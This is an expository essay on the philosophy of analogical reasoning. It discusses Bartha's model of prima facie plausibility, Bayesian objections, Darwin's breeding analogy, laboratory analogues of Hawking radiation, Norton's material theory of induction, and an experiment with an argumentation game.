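When an argument passes both tests, Bartha calls its conclusion prima facie plausible, by which he does not mean probably true. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he distinguishes two notions of plausibility that writers on analogy often conflate.

On one notion, plausibility is a degree of probability. Mill took this view and had a method for calculating the degree. He held that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, any further property of one has a probability of 0.9 of belonging to the other. The two cars agree in three of the five features the seller compared, so Mill's method gives a probability of 0.6 that the seller's car would also fetch about £6,000. It gives the same probability that both car radios are tuned to the same station.

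On the other notion, a hypothesis is plausible if there is enough reason to take it seriously and investigate it. Plausibility in this sense has no degrees. Bartha calls this notion modal because it concerns what might be the case, but it requires more than bare possibility. Priestley's analogy, for example, gave a reason to investigate one of many possible laws of electric force. The physicist Norman Campbell similarly said that only an analogy distinguished Joseph Fourier's theory of heat conduction from the many other theories that could explain the same laws. Campbell thought a theory needed an analogy to be valuable. Bartha prefers the weaker claim that a good analogy is enough to make a theory worth taking seriously, unless something defeats it.

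The second notion cannot be reduced to the first by counting a hypothesis as plausible whenever its probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.01. Suppose a burglar is known to live in a village of 50 people. With no other information, each villager has a probability of 0.02 of being the burglar, which is above the threshold. If the burglar is instead known to live in a town of 1,000, each resident has a probability of 0.001, which is below it. Yet the police have no more reason to single out a particular villager than a particular resident of the town. A footprint that matches one person's boots would give them such a reason in either place.

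Bartha reads the arguments about boxes, meperidine and electric force as attempts to establish prima facie plausibility, while Reid may have meant his argument about the planets to establish a degree of probability. The difference affects how we should criticize them. Most textbook guidelines list what makes an analogy stronger or weaker, so they don't directly apply to an argument meant only to show that its conclusion is plausible enough to pass a threshold.

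### Darwin's letter to Henslow

Charles Darwin used both notions in a single sentence. In a letter of 8 May 1860 to his old teacher J. S. Henslow, he answered the geologist Adam Sedgwick's complaint that *On the Origin of Species* departed from the spirit of inductive philosophy. Darwin asked why he might not invent the hypothesis of natural selection and test whether it explained many facts about geography, fossils, classification and embryos. He added in brackets that the hypothesis was "in some very slight degree in itself probable", given the analogy with domestic breeding and what people knew about variation and the struggle for existence.

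The words in brackets sound like Mill, since they mention a degree of probability. But Darwin uses that degree to defend his right to try the hypothesis out, not to argue that natural selection is true. He expects the real support to come from the facts it explains. In a postscript, he says he could understand Sedgwick denying that natural selection explains large classes of facts, but that this is very different from accusing Darwin of a wrong method. Prima facie plausibility fits Darwin's purpose better than a probability does.

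The letter is weaker evidence about the analogy itself, because Darwin names two other grounds for the slight probability and doesn't say how much of it comes from breeding. He also compares his hypothesis with the wave theory of light, which assumed both the ether and the waves in it. If scientists were free to invent these, he could have claimed the same freedom without the analogy to breeding.

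Some historians and philosophers deny that Darwin argued by analogy. White, Hodge and Radick (2021), in *Rebuttals of the Revisionists*, reply to four of them. One, James Lennox, thinks Darwin relied on thought experiments. Another, Richard Richards, reads the *Origin* as an experimental report in which domestic varieties that have gone feral show natural selection at work.

Radick, Hodge and White (2021) think that Darwin's analogy supports more than a slight probability. In *Darwin's Argument by Analogy*, they explain that people have used the name "argument by analogy" for both the weak argument from shared properties and an argument, going back to Euclid and Aristotle, that compares relationships in the form "A is to B as C is to D". On their reading, breeders are to new varieties as nature is to new species, and because nature is the more powerful selector, it can produce the greater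 effect.

Many of Darwin's contemporaries drew the opposite conclusion. Gibson (2025), in *Conceptual Revision*, points out that breeders had never produced anything that was uncontroversially a new species, so the analogy seemed to show that selection could not produce one. Breeders also controlled which animals mated, and nature had no obvious equivalent. In Bartha's terms, control over mating looked like a critical factor known to be absent from the target.

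Darwin answered by correcting the account of the source. People who keep their most useful animals alive during a famine, without arranging any matings, also change the breed over time, because those animals leave more offspring. Control over mating was therefore not critical, and differences in the number of offspring were enough. Gibson argues that Darwin also had to show that organisms could vary almost without limit and the Earth was old and stable enough for small changes to accumulate. These revisions matter whichever form the analogy takes. They also matter whether its conclusion is slightly probable or just worth investigating, since the argument would have failed either way if control over mating had been critical.

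### Why analogies fit badly into Bayesian confirmation

Bayesians represent confidence in a hypothesis H as a probability. Evidence E confirms H, relative to background knowledge K, if

Pr(H | E and K) > Pr(H | K)

Bartha finds three obstacles to treating an analogical argument as evidence in this sense. One is that E has to be a single statement, and it isn't clear what that statement would be. Priestley's argument includes facts about gravity, a geometrical derivation, a fact about charged spheres and a judgement about which of these correspond. The derivation is a piece of reasoning, and it is hard to see what it would mean to observe it.

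Even if someone could write all this as one statement E, Priestley's background knowledge K would already include it. "E and K" would then be equivalent to K, and the two probabilities would be equal. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. A Bayesian may answer by asking how probable the inverse-square law would have been for someone who did not know about the sphere. But Bartha's remaining obstacle is that people often use analogies to introduce hypotheses that nobody has considered before, and these may have no earlier probability for the evidence to raise.

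This limits what the calculation for Franklin's twelve particulars can achieve, because someone has to supply the prior odds, and the similarities count as evidence only if they are new information.

A Bayesian also can't simply add a rule to raise the probability of a hypothesis when she finds a good analogy for it. Bas van Fraassen objected that any rule for raising probabilities without new evidence exposes the believer to a sure loss. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis H a probability of 0.1 today, and her rule will raise it to 0.2 tomorrow although she will learn nothing new. Today she considers £10 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if H is true, so she is willing to sell one. Tomorrow she will consider £20 fair and be willing to buy it back at that price. Anyone who knows her rule can make both trades and gain £10, whether or not H is true.

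In his review of Bartha, Easwaran raises a further difficulty about mathematics. An ideal Bayesian is certain of every logical truth, and so would have given the theorem about cubes a probability of 1 before hearing about rectangles. Easwaran lists this among four standard problems for Bayesianism, along with old evidence, new theories and the choice of prior probabilities. He observes that Bartha runs into all four and solves none, but shows how the remedies Bayesians have proposed could give analogy a role.

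Nappo (2022), in *Confirmation by analogy*, does not accept that analogies and confirmation are such a poor match. He proposes a way to represent the support from analogies in Bayesian terms, and finds that the arguments with confirming power under this representation are largely those that satisfy Hesse's criteria. If he is right, the obstacles require a more careful choice of E and K, but the novel hypothesis would still lack a starting probability.

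### A prior that is not negligible

Bartha links his account to probability by suggesting that a good analogy entitles a hypothesis to a prior probability that is not negligible. Bayesians such as Harold Jeffreys and Wesley Salmon had already argued that a seriously proposed hypothesis needs a prior high enough that observations could make it the preferred one, and Salmon thought analogy was among the most important ways to show that a hypothesis is serious. Since the analogy supports the prior, before the hypothesis is tested, it doesn't have to count as evidence.

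Suppose that a hypothesis has a prior of 0.02, and that a test then gives a result 20 times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

(0.02 × 20) / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98) ≈ 0.29

The table compares this prior with two others, assuming that each further test is independent and gives an equally favourable result.

| Prior | After one result | After two | After five |
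|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 | over 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. A prior of one in a million can be raised to a credible level, but only through several expensive tests, which nobody would run for every such idea. How small a prior is negligible therefore depends on how much evidence researchers can hope to collect. In mathematics, where trying a few cases may take a minute, even a tiny prior may not be negligible.

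The arithmetic shows the effect of a prior of 0.02, but not why an analogy should justify assigning one. Bartha relies on an argument from symmetry between the two domains to justify it. He also allows "partial probability assignments", in which a person working in an unfamiliar field has probabilities for some statements but not yet for others.

Easwaran suggests representing this ignorance with a set of probability functions instead. A buyer who knows little about a used car has a range of values in mind, and a scientist who knows little about a theory could likewise have a range of priors. The theory is plausible if the analogy leads her to include some quite large priors in that range. If her priors run from 0.001 to 0.2, for example, the same favourable result moves the range to between about 0.02 and 0.83. The upper end made the theory worth testing, although the lower end shows that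 she was never committed to it.

A range of probabilities suits Bartha's conclusion better than a single number, since he does not want analogies to give a precise degree of plausibility. However, ignorance also produces wide ranges. Someone who knows nothing about a sealed box might let the probability that it contains a violin be anything from 0 to 1, which includes large values. The set would need to exclude large priors unless there is a reason for them, such as an analogy that passes both tests. Otherwise every hypothesis about an unknown target would be plausible. Also, if the lower end of the range started at exactly 0, no evidence would raise it.

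### Incompatible conclusions and rival analogies

Two incompatible conclusions can both be worth investigating, even though they cannot both be more probable than not. In the eighteenth century, one could argue that light is a wave because it reflects from a mirror as sound echoes from a cliff. One could also argue that light is a stream of particles because it leaves a mirror at the same angle it arrived, like a ball bouncing off a wall. Both analogies explain reflection, and neither refutes the other.

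The particle and wave theories disagreed about the speed of light in water, which gave physicists something to test. When light enters water at an angle i from the perpendicular, it bends to a smaller angle r, and sin i / sin r is about 1.33. On the particle theory, the water pulls each particle inwards without changing its speed along the surface, so v₁ sin i = v₂ sin r, where v₁ is the speed in air and v₂ the speed in water. Light should therefore travel about 1.33 times as fast in water as in air. On the wave theory, sin i / sin r equals v₁/v₂, so light in water should travel at about 0.75 times its speed in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, as the wave theory predicted. Anyone who had dismissed both analogies because they conflicted would have had no reason to make the measurement.

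So a critic cannot defeat an analogy just by producing another with the opposite conclusion. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a "(clearly superior) rival analogical argument" might defeat one, as might inconsistency within the hypothesis or with accepted theory. The entry doesn't say when a rival is clearly superior, and Bartha's two tests don't mention rivals.

The used car example suggests that a rival analogy can win by revealing a relevant difference that the first argument left out. The seller's car has been in an accident, while the first neighbour's had a clean record. Suppose that a second neighbour sold a car of the same make, age and mileage for £5,000, and that it had an equally sound engine and had been repaired after a similar accident. This car matches the seller's in everything that made the first comparison relevant, and also in its accident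 history, which affects the price. The seller no longer has a reason to expect £6,000, because the second sale suggests that the clean record helped the first neighbour to get that much.

If instead the second neighbour's car had been in an accident but had twice the mileage, each source would resemble the seller's car in a relevant way that the other did not. The seller might think one comparison was closer, but both prices would still be plausible.

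A closer analogy that doesn't defeat its rival can still affect what people do first. Easwaran notes that a buyer with little time for research may choose the car with more known points in its favour, while a buyer with more time will look into both. He thinks scientists and mathematicians are usually like the second buyer. But when an experiment takes ten years or a laboratory can afford only one, they have to rank hypotheses that are all plausible, and they can't do that by prima facie plausibility alone.

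### Three grades of analogical inference

Some analogies support much more than a decision to investigate. In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha (2022) distinguishes strong, intermediate and weak analogical inferences. An inference's strength depends on the background generalization, a statement that covers both source and target, and on how well established that generalization is.

| Grade | Background generalization | Example | What the argument supports |
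|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | an accepted law covers both domains | Froude's model ships | a numerical prediction |
| Intermediate | evidence supports it, with known gaps | mice engineered to have spinal muscular atrophy | a conclusion with substantial support |
| Weak | it might be true, for all anyone knows | atoms as vibrating strings | a hypothesis worth testing |

William Froude, a Victorian engineer, predicted a ship's resistance in water by towing a small model of it. Part of that resistance comes from the waves the hull makes. Under Froude's law, if two hulls of the same shape move at speeds proportional to the square roots of their lengths, their wave resistances are proportional to the cubes of their lengths. A ship 16 times as long as its model must therefore move 4 times as fast for the comparison to hold, so the model is towed at 3 knots to predict the ship's wave resistance at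 12. The ship's wave resistance is then 16³ = 4,096 times the model's.

The law does not cover friction between the hull and the water. The model would have to move 16 times as fast as the ship, at 192 knots, to reproduce the ship's friction conditions in the same water, so no single speed can satisfy both the law and the friction conditions. Froude estimated the friction separately by towing planks. He subtracted the model's friction from its total resistance, used his law to scale up the remainder, and added the friction he had calculated for the ship. In the early 1870s he compared his predictions with measurements on a full-size warship, HMS Greyhound.

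Froude still needed the model because his law gives the ratio between two resistances, not the resistance of any particular hull. But once he had the law, a critic would have to find a fault in it or in its application, such as a model with the wrong shape. The critic could no longer reply that the ship might differ from the model in some unknown way.

In spinal muscular atrophy, people lose the nerve cells that control their muscles. Most patients lack a working SMN1 gene, which makes a protein that these cells need. Humans also have a similar gene, SMN2, but it makes only a little of the working protein. Mice have a single gene of this kind, and mouse embryos without it die. Researchers therefore removed the mouse gene and inserted human SMN2. The resulting mice developed a similar disease, and those with more copies of SMN2 had milder symptoms, as is also true of patients.

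The background generalization here is that a shortage of this protein causes the disease in both species, so raising the amount of protein will help in both. The researchers built the critical factors into the source, which Schaumann could not do with morphine, and they also had evidence from patients. But they had no law to convert a result in mice into one in children, and the general conclusion carried over better than the details of treatment. In severely affected mice, raising the protein throughout the body extended life far more than raising it in the nervous system alone, but nusinersen, a drug that makes SMN2 produce more working protein, helps children when doctors inject it into the spinal fluid.

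A weak inference needs only potential for generalization in its background generalization. An argument's grade can change as knowledge grows. Schaumann's inference from curled tails to pain relief was weak in 1934, but it is intermediate when made today with knowledge of the receptors that mice and humans share.

### Whether laboratory analogues confirm Hawking radiation

The grades bear on a current dispute in the philosophy of physics. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit faint thermal radiation. The radiation from a black hole with the mass of the sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and the microwave radiation that fills space, at 2.7 degrees, would mask it. Nobody expects to observe Hawking's radiation directly in the near future.

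In 1981 William Unruh showed that a fluid could imitate the relevant part of a black hole. Where the fluid flows faster than sound, sound waves cannot travel upstream, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. The equations for sound near the edge of this region have the same form as those in Hawking's calculation, so these "dumb holes" should emit faint thermal sound. Physicists have since built some dumb holes and reported signs of this radiation.

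In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) argue that detecting the Hawking effect in diverse laboratory systems could confirm Hawking radiation in black holes. They distinguish this from an ordinary analogical argument. It avoids the problem of old evidence because a laboratory detection is new evidence.

The case depends on a background generalization often called universality. Hawking's calculation follows waves back to extremely short wavelengths, where nobody knows whether its physical assumptions hold. The equations for a fluid likewise can't be trusted at every scale, since they fail at distances smaller than the spacing between atoms. If fluids radiate anyway, perhaps the effect does not depend on the short-distance details, and black holes radiate too.

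A simplified calculation shows how this would work. Suppose universality has a probability of 0.5. If it is true, a laboratory system would radiate with probability 0.9 and black holes with probability 0.8. If it is false, these probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.2. Before any experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is 0.5. Detecting radiation in one laboratory system raises the probability of universality to 0.75 and that of black-hole radiation to 0.65. A detection in a second, independent system raises the probability of black-hole radiation to 0.74, but no number of detections can raise it above 0.8.

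If physicists were already nearly certain that a system would radiate, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, detecting the effect there would raise the probability for black holes only to about 0.51. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, reach a similar result with their own Bayesian model. Physicists learn less about black holes from systems they understand well, such as ultracold gases called Bose–Einstein condensates, than from systems they are less confident about, such as superfluid helium-3.

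In *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference* (2020), Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter find that this model covers two of the three types of confirmation by analogy they identify. They propose supplementing it with Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. For example, if noisy instruments left physicists only 90% sure of the first detection above, this rule would raise the probability of black-hole radiation to about 0.61 instead of 0.65.

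The more basic objection is that such calculations assume what they are meant to show. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that an experiment on a fluid bears on black holes only if the framework behind Hawking's calculation describes black holes correctly, which nobody has been able to check. In the calculation above, the assumption lies in the figures 0.8 and 0.2, which make universality relevant to black holes. If both were 0.5, no laboratory result would change the conclusion about black holes.

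A Bayesian can reply that the framework doesn't have to be certain. Suppose that it has only a 10% chance of describing black holes, and that otherwise universality has no bearing on them and the probability of radiation is 0.5. The first detection then raises the probability of black-hole radiation from 0.5 to 0.515. This confirmation is slight, and any larger increase would come mostly from prior confidence in the framework. The experiment doesn't raise that confidence, so Crowther and colleagues seem right about the main point, even if "beg the question" is too strong.

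Bartha's overlap test gives a similar result, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that dumb holes and black holes have no known similarities that could support an ordinary analogical argument. Their equations match, but the equations for black holes may be wrong. Doctors could test patients for the missing gene before relying on the mice, but physicists have no comparable test for a black hole.

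## Why passing the tests should count, and Norton's objection

When an analogical argument passes Bartha's two tests, the target has at least one of the critical factors and is not known to lack any. Bartha still has to explain why this is a reason to investigate the conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he describes a dilemma for any such explanation. A general justification has to pick out analogical arguments by their form, but bad ones, such as the argument about swans, have the same form as good ones, so it would justify the bad ones too.

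Keynes attempted a general justification, assuming that no object is so complex that its qualities fall into infinitely many independent groups. With some further assumptions, he showed that shared features raise the probability of another shared feature. But as Hesse pointed out, his argument works only when the two things have no known differences, so it would not help the car seller, whose car, unlike the neighbour's, has been in an accident.

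Bartha avoids the dilemma by justifying less. He defends only arguments that pass his tests, and he claims only that their conclusions deserve investigation.

### The car buyer's live options

Bartha's book introduces the justification with the example of someone shopping for a used car. Easwaran considers this the most significant argument in the book and sets it out in stages in his review. First, the buyer sees two cars that are the same in everything she cares about, including price, so it would be irrational for her to prefer one to the other.

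Next, suppose she cares only about make, mileage and engine. Both cars are the same make. She knows the first car's mileage but not the second's, and she knows nothing about either engine. Bartha claims that if the first car is still a live option for her, the second should be too.

This is because the second car might turn out to be just like the first. Suppose both cost £5,500, and the first would be worth £7,000 to her with a sound engine and £4,000 with a worn one. The second would be worth the same amounts if it has the same mileage, less if its mileage is higher, and more if its mileage is lower, so its value might range from £2,500 to £8,000. This range includes both possible values of the first car, so if the first could turn out to be worth buying, the second could too.

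The converse does not hold. If a red 2006 Toyota Prius is a live option, then so is a car the buyer knows only to be a red Toyota. But a buyer who wants a 2009 SUV can rule out the Prius and still be interested in the red Toyota.

Bartha then replaces the cars with domains. If feature Q is plausible in one domain, and a second domain shares a relevant feature with the first and has no known relevant difference from it, then Q should be plausible in the second domain too.

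This last step changes the meaning of "live option". The buyer has perhaps forty cars to choose from, and her live options are those she has not ruled out. A scientist who has not ruled out a hypothesis may still have no reason to spend a year on it, because she has not ruled out countless others either. Prima facie plausibility requires more than not being ruled out, which is all the comparison of ranges shows about the second car.

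### The imagined earlier moment

The 2020 version of the argument goes further by introducing an imagined moment in the past. Bartha calls the present t₁. The arguer now knows that all the critical factors X₁, ..., Xₙ hold in the source, and that the source has Q. In the target, the arguer knows only that the first m factors hold. Now imagine an earlier moment, t₀, at which the arguer knew no more about the source than about the target today:

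| | Source, at t₁ | Source, at t₀ | Target, at t₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First m critical factors | known to hold | known to hold | known to hold |
| Remaining critical factors | known to hold | unknown | unknown |
| Q, or Q* in the target | known to hold | unknown | in question |

Such a moment need not have occurred. In the car example, t₀ would be a time when the seller knew the make, age and mileage of the neighbour's car but did not know that its engine was sound or what the car would sell for.

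The argument then has two steps:

1. **Reflection.** At t₀, the seller might later come to regard £6,000 as a serious possibility for the neighbour's car. The seller should therefore not dismiss that price at t₀.
2. **Symmetry.** The seller now knows the same things about the seller's own car as about the neighbour's car at t₀. The seller should therefore not dismiss £6,000 for this car either.

The same reasoning applies to Schaumann. If we ignore his knowledge that morphine kills pain and consider only its chemical structure and its effect on the tails of mice, morphine at t₀ is in the same position as meperidine in 1934. It would have been a mistake to dismiss morphine as a possible painkiller then, so it would also have been a mistake to dismiss meperidine.

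The second step relies on van Fraassen's principle that "problems which are essentially the same must receive essentially the same solution". Bartha adapts it to cases of partial knowledge: if two problems might be essentially the same, they might have essentially the same solution. This version is much weaker than the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all the alternatives when nothing favours one of them.

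Symmetry seems sound as long as the list of critical factors is complete and the arguer considers all the relevant evidence. If the seller's car emits blue smoke, it still passes Bartha's second test on a literal reading. But the neighbour's car was not smoking at t₀, so the seller's evidence about the two cars no longer matches and the Symmetry step fails. Bartha's justification therefore supports the stricter reading of the test, on which strong evidence against a critical factor can defeat an argument.

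Reflection is harder to accept. Van Fraassen's original principle of that name concerns degrees of belief. Someone who is sure that she will rationally give a statement a probability of 0.7 tomorrow should give it 0.7 today. Bartha's version instead starts from what the arguer might come to think, and almost anything might come to seem plausible. If the burglar lives in a town of 1,000 people, then for each resident, the police might find a footprint tomorrow that matches that person's boots and makes them a serious suspect. This does not make all 1,000 residents serious suspects today.

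The same problem arises in an argument about a raffle, which passes both tests. A neighbour has won a raffle with a million tickets. The two critical factors in her win are that she had a ticket and that the organizers drew its number. Someone with a ticket for next year's equally large raffle shares the first factor, and nobody knows that the second will fail. By analogy, it is plausible that this ticket will win. The symmetry holds, since the new ticket has the same chance of winning as the neighbour's ticket had before the draw, but that chance was tiny.

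Reflection supports a serious possibility only if the remaining critical factors have a reasonable chance of holding. If the arguer at t₀ has a chance c of later giving Q a probability of p, she should already give Q a probability of at least c × p. With c = 0.2 and p = 0.8, this is 0.16, which is easily enough to make Q worth investigating. For the raffle, c is one in a million, so even a later probability of 1 guarantees a probability of only 0.000001 now.

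Bartha could answer that a plausible hypothesis deserves more or less investigation depending on how interesting it is and how much effort the investigation takes. But people check their raffle tickets because the prize is large and checking takes a few seconds, and they would do so even if they had never heard of the neighbour.

### Whether one shared factor is enough

In the encyclopedia entry, Bartha admits a "residual worry" that his justification proves too much, because the model may be too vague or too permissive. Easwaran had a similar worry about requiring only one shared feature, but the argument about the car buyer removed most of it.

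The worry arises because neither version of the justification explains why the target must share any critical factor with the source. A car that the buyer knows nothing about has the widest range of possible values, so the comparison of ranges makes it a live option too. In the 2020 version, if the seller knows nothing about the target, we can choose a t₀ at which the seller knew nothing about the source, and both steps work as before. The overlap test excludes these cases, but it needs a separate justification.

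One possible reason for the test is that each factor known to hold in the target removes one way for the conclusion to fail. Suppose an argument has four critical factors, and each independently has a 1/2 chance of holding in the target. The probability that all four hold is 1/16. It rises to 1/8 if the arguer learns that one holds, and to 1/2 if she learns that three do. On this view, a single shared factor supports the conclusion, but often only slightly.

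Leniency may also suit the model's purpose. *Possibility, relevant similarity, and structural knowledge* quotes Bartha's book, which calls the assessment of the target "plausibility screening". People who design a screening test usually accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real case, because a second test can correct a false alarm. This is reasonable where the second test takes little effort, as it often does in mathematics.

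### The argument from legal precedent

Bartha's second justification is pragmatic and based on the practice of following precedent. Courts in countries such as England must decide relevantly similar cases in the same way. Judges look for the reasoning behind an earlier decision and apply it to the new case, as when they extended the ruling about the snail in the ginger beer to the collapsed lift.

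According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this practice has two main benefits. It makes decisions predictable, so people can plan. It also lets the law change gradually, because judges who think an earlier case was a mistake can limit its effect by finding differences between it and new cases. Bartha suggests that analogy in science strikes a similar balance. It favours hypotheses that are simple and fit existing beliefs, but it also leads to new research and sometimes unifies two subjects. Priestley's hypothesis, for example, applied a familiar kind of law to a force whose law nobody knew.

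Easwaran thinks this argument fails. A good balance between stability and change does not justify a practice if another practice achieves a better one, and Bartha does not consider enough alternatives to analogy, in law or in science, to show why courts must use it and why scientists may. French courts, for instance, decide cases under a written code and have no formal duty to follow earlier decisions, yet people in France can still plan their affairs. Scientists could start with whichever hypotheses are cheapest to test instead of relying on analogy.

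The argument is itself an analogy between law and science, so we can also apply Bartha's tests to it. One reason to follow precedent is that people outside the court rely on its decisions. Nobody relies in this way on which hypotheses a physicist chooses to investigate, and a research community may even benefit when its members choose unpredictably. If public reliance is a critical factor, the argument has a critical disanalogy. Bartha could reply that only the balance between stability and change is critical, but then he would need the comparison with other practices that Easwaran finds missing.

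If the argument succeeded, it would justify only the general practice of reasoning by analogy. The practice could be worthwhile even if many individual arguments were bad, so Bartha would still need the Symmetry argument to show why any particular one deserves attention.

### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton rejects the project of finding general rules for analogy. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he says that the rules of a successful logic would have to apply to every subject and depend only on the form of the statements, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same no matter what we count. Deductive logic meets this standard. For example, we may infer "B" from "if A, then B" and "A", whatever A and B are about.

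The simplest rule for analogy is that if one thing is P, and a second thing resembles it in being M, then the second thing is P too. This rule has obvious counterexamples, so logicians add conditions, such as a connection between M and P. The improved rule also has counterexamples, so they add more. Norton sees Hesse's and Bartha's theories as the latest additions, and he objects that they are "never quite embellished enough". He argues that however detailed the rule becomes, people still have to use intuition to fill some gap between it and a real argument.

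Norton also thinks Bartha's model leads to a regress. Because the model distinguishes several kinds of association, it would need a further schema for each. With beta-blockers, for example, pharmacologists using the model have to identify the causes without which the animals' hearts would not have slowed. Inferring these causes from experiments is another kind of inductive reasoning. If analogy needs a formal schema, so does this reasoning, and Norton expects its schema to have gaps as well.

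Norton nevertheless accepts that Hesse and Bartha have significantly enriched the simple rule. Bartha reports Norton as saying that a formal analysis of analogy, if one could succeed, would probably go in this direction.

### Galileo's mountains

Norton proposes that facts, not rules, justify analogical arguments. Each good argument depends on what he calls a fact of analogy, which covers both the source and the target. The arguer combines this with further facts about the target to reach the conclusion. The fact of analogy is usually a conjecture, so the arguer takes some risk in accepting it.

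Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610, Galileo looked at the moon through his telescope and saw points of light in the dark part, ahead of the advancing sunlight. These points eventually joined the bright part. The same thing happens on Earth at dawn, when the sun lights the mountain peaks while the plains are still in shadow. Galileo concluded that the points of light were mountain peaks.

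Here the fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight produce the patterns of light and shadow on both the Earth and the moon. This fact even allowed Galileo to estimate the height of the mountains. A ray that just touches the moon's surface at the edge of the bright part continues in a straight line until it hits the peak. If R is the moon's radius, d is the distance along the ray from the edge to the peak, and h is the peak's height, then R, d and R + h are the sides of a right-angled triangle, so

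(R + h)² = R² + d²

Galileo took R to be about 1,000 miles and saw lit peaks about 100 miles from the edge. This gives h = √1,010,000 − 1,000, or about 5 miles. He reported a height of more than four miles.

This calculation doesn't involve the Earth. Galileo could have replaced the Earth with a lamp and a crumpled ball of paper, since the same optics applies to any uneven object lit from one side. Norton accepts this and says the inference depends less on analogy than on including the moon in a larger class of illuminated bodies.

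Bartha agrees that Norton's theory works well for Galileo's argument. The argument also fits Bartha's explanatory pattern, since mountains explain the points of light on Earth and would explain those on the moon. But Bartha's tests show only that lunar mountains were worth investigating, whereas Galileo had good reason to believe in them. Galileo's additional confidence came from well-supported knowledge of how light travels, which is central to the argument on Norton's theory.

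### The general fact as a goal

Bartha first replies to Norton that he never meant to provide a logic, although he admits that he and Hesse occasionally used the phrase "logic of analogy". He calls the articulation model quasi-formal. Its central rule, that an argument passing both tests has a plausible conclusion, is formal and applies to every subject, but the choice of critical factors and their counterparts depends on context. Bartha also accepts that he takes existing accounts of causation and explanation for granted, so the regress is not the problem for him that it would be for someone who claimed to offer a complete logic.

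He adds that Norton's theory has gaps of the same kind. Norton advises arguers to find a fact that covers both domains and to look for evidence of it, but gives no rule for finding one. If that is acceptable in Norton's theory, it should also be acceptable for Bartha to give no complete procedure for finding critical factors.

Bartha's main reply is that in many good analogical arguments, the arguer compares two domains in the hope of finding a general fact, rather than starting from one. Bartha quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that analogies in mathematics allow us "to perceive the possibility of generalization".

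The argument about rectangles and boxes illustrates this. The general fact behind the wire-frame version is that when several positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is greatest if they are all equal. Someone who knew this could deduce the result about cubes immediately, without using rectangles. Without knowing it, a person could still see that each part of the proof for rectangles has a counterpart for boxes, and reasonably conjecture the result about cubes. The general fact usually comes later, when a mathematician asks why both results are true.

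Norton applies his theory only to empirical science, as Bartha acknowledges, so the mathematical examples show at most that the theory is narrow. The acoustical analogy for hydrogen is a fairer test. The obvious fact of analogy would be that atoms vibrate like strings or tuning forks. On Norton's theory, physicists needed independent evidence for this before they could use it, and they had none, so their argument was unwarranted. Bartha instead treats the claim that atoms vibrate this way as the conclusion, and the search for whole-number ratios as a test of it.

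Norton could accept that the argument was unwarranted. Physicists had a hunch, tested it, and found it was wrong. But they had some reason for choosing this hunch over others, since musical instruments were a known source of waves with only certain frequencies. If that doesn't count as a reason under Norton's theory, the theory provides no way to distinguish the acoustical analogy from a random guess.

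Norton could also use a weaker fact, because he allows facts of analogy to be vague or merely probable. One such fact might be that things that give off waves at only a few frequencies often vibrate in a few fixed patterns. Musical instruments support this to some extent, and it would give physicists a weak reason to expect the same of atoms. But the weaker the fact, the closer Norton gets to Bartha's condition that a generalization covering both domains might be true. Bartha suggests that Norton's theory may be a special case of his own, in which the arguer already has the generalization instead of hoping to find it. This seems right for deciding when an argument deserves attention. Once someone has good evidence for the generalization, as Galileo did, Norton's theory is the better guide to how far to trust the conclusion.

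### How much is left to judgement

Bartha's replies show only that a theory can be useful despite the gaps Norton found, not that the gaps can be removed. Easwaran, who objects to leaving part of the evaluation to "good judgment", also finds the book's account of similarity too imprecise. Bartha recommends several precise models of similarity, each suited to a different kind of argument. He denies that similarity is always a matter of shared and unshared properties, or that a one-to-one match of structure is the best way to represent it. Easwaran replies that even Bartha's separate models are less precise than one might like. If he is right, two careful people could apply the articulation model to the same analogy and reach opposite results.

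*WG-A* (Cooper, Fields and colleagues, 2020) describes Warrant Game – Analogy, an online game that applies Bartha's model by giving its advocate and critic strict rules. A warrant is a general rule that connects premises with a conclusion. In one game, the source is cheating on an exam, which is wrong, and the target is lying on a résumé. The advocate has to write a single rule that covers both, such as "if something is dishonest, it is wrong". The critic can answer with a counterexample, such as white lies, or object that the rule does not fit one of the cases. The advocate then rewords the rule or disputes the objection. The players cannot chat, so they have little opportunity to wander off the subject.

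The researchers tested the game on 64 people recruited online. For an hour, 44 played the game while the other 20 discussed the same analogies in pairs in a chat room. Everyone then took a test of scientific argumentation, which included telling claims apart from data, and the researchers offered them a small payment to repeat it three days later. The two groups did about equally well on the first test. On the second, the players did better than the chat group (p = 0.016) and better than they had the first time (p = 0.038).

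These results are weaker than they look. Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which consider only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. When they analysed the two tests together, the p-value was 0.099 for the difference between the groups and 0.128 for the difference in how much the groups improved. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, although Cooper and colleagues describe the first as significant. Their statistics also imply that the comparison included only 25 of the 44 players, and those who came back may have been the most interested.

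In a second experiment, 34 people played the game and 14 used the chat room, then all of them judged a deliberately flawed analogy. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Players who listed more weaknesses gave lower ratings, but the number of strengths they listed made no difference. In the chat group, both numbers mattered. The players' result would fit Bartha's model, in which one critical disanalogy can outweigh any number of similarities, but the researchers say more experiments are needed.

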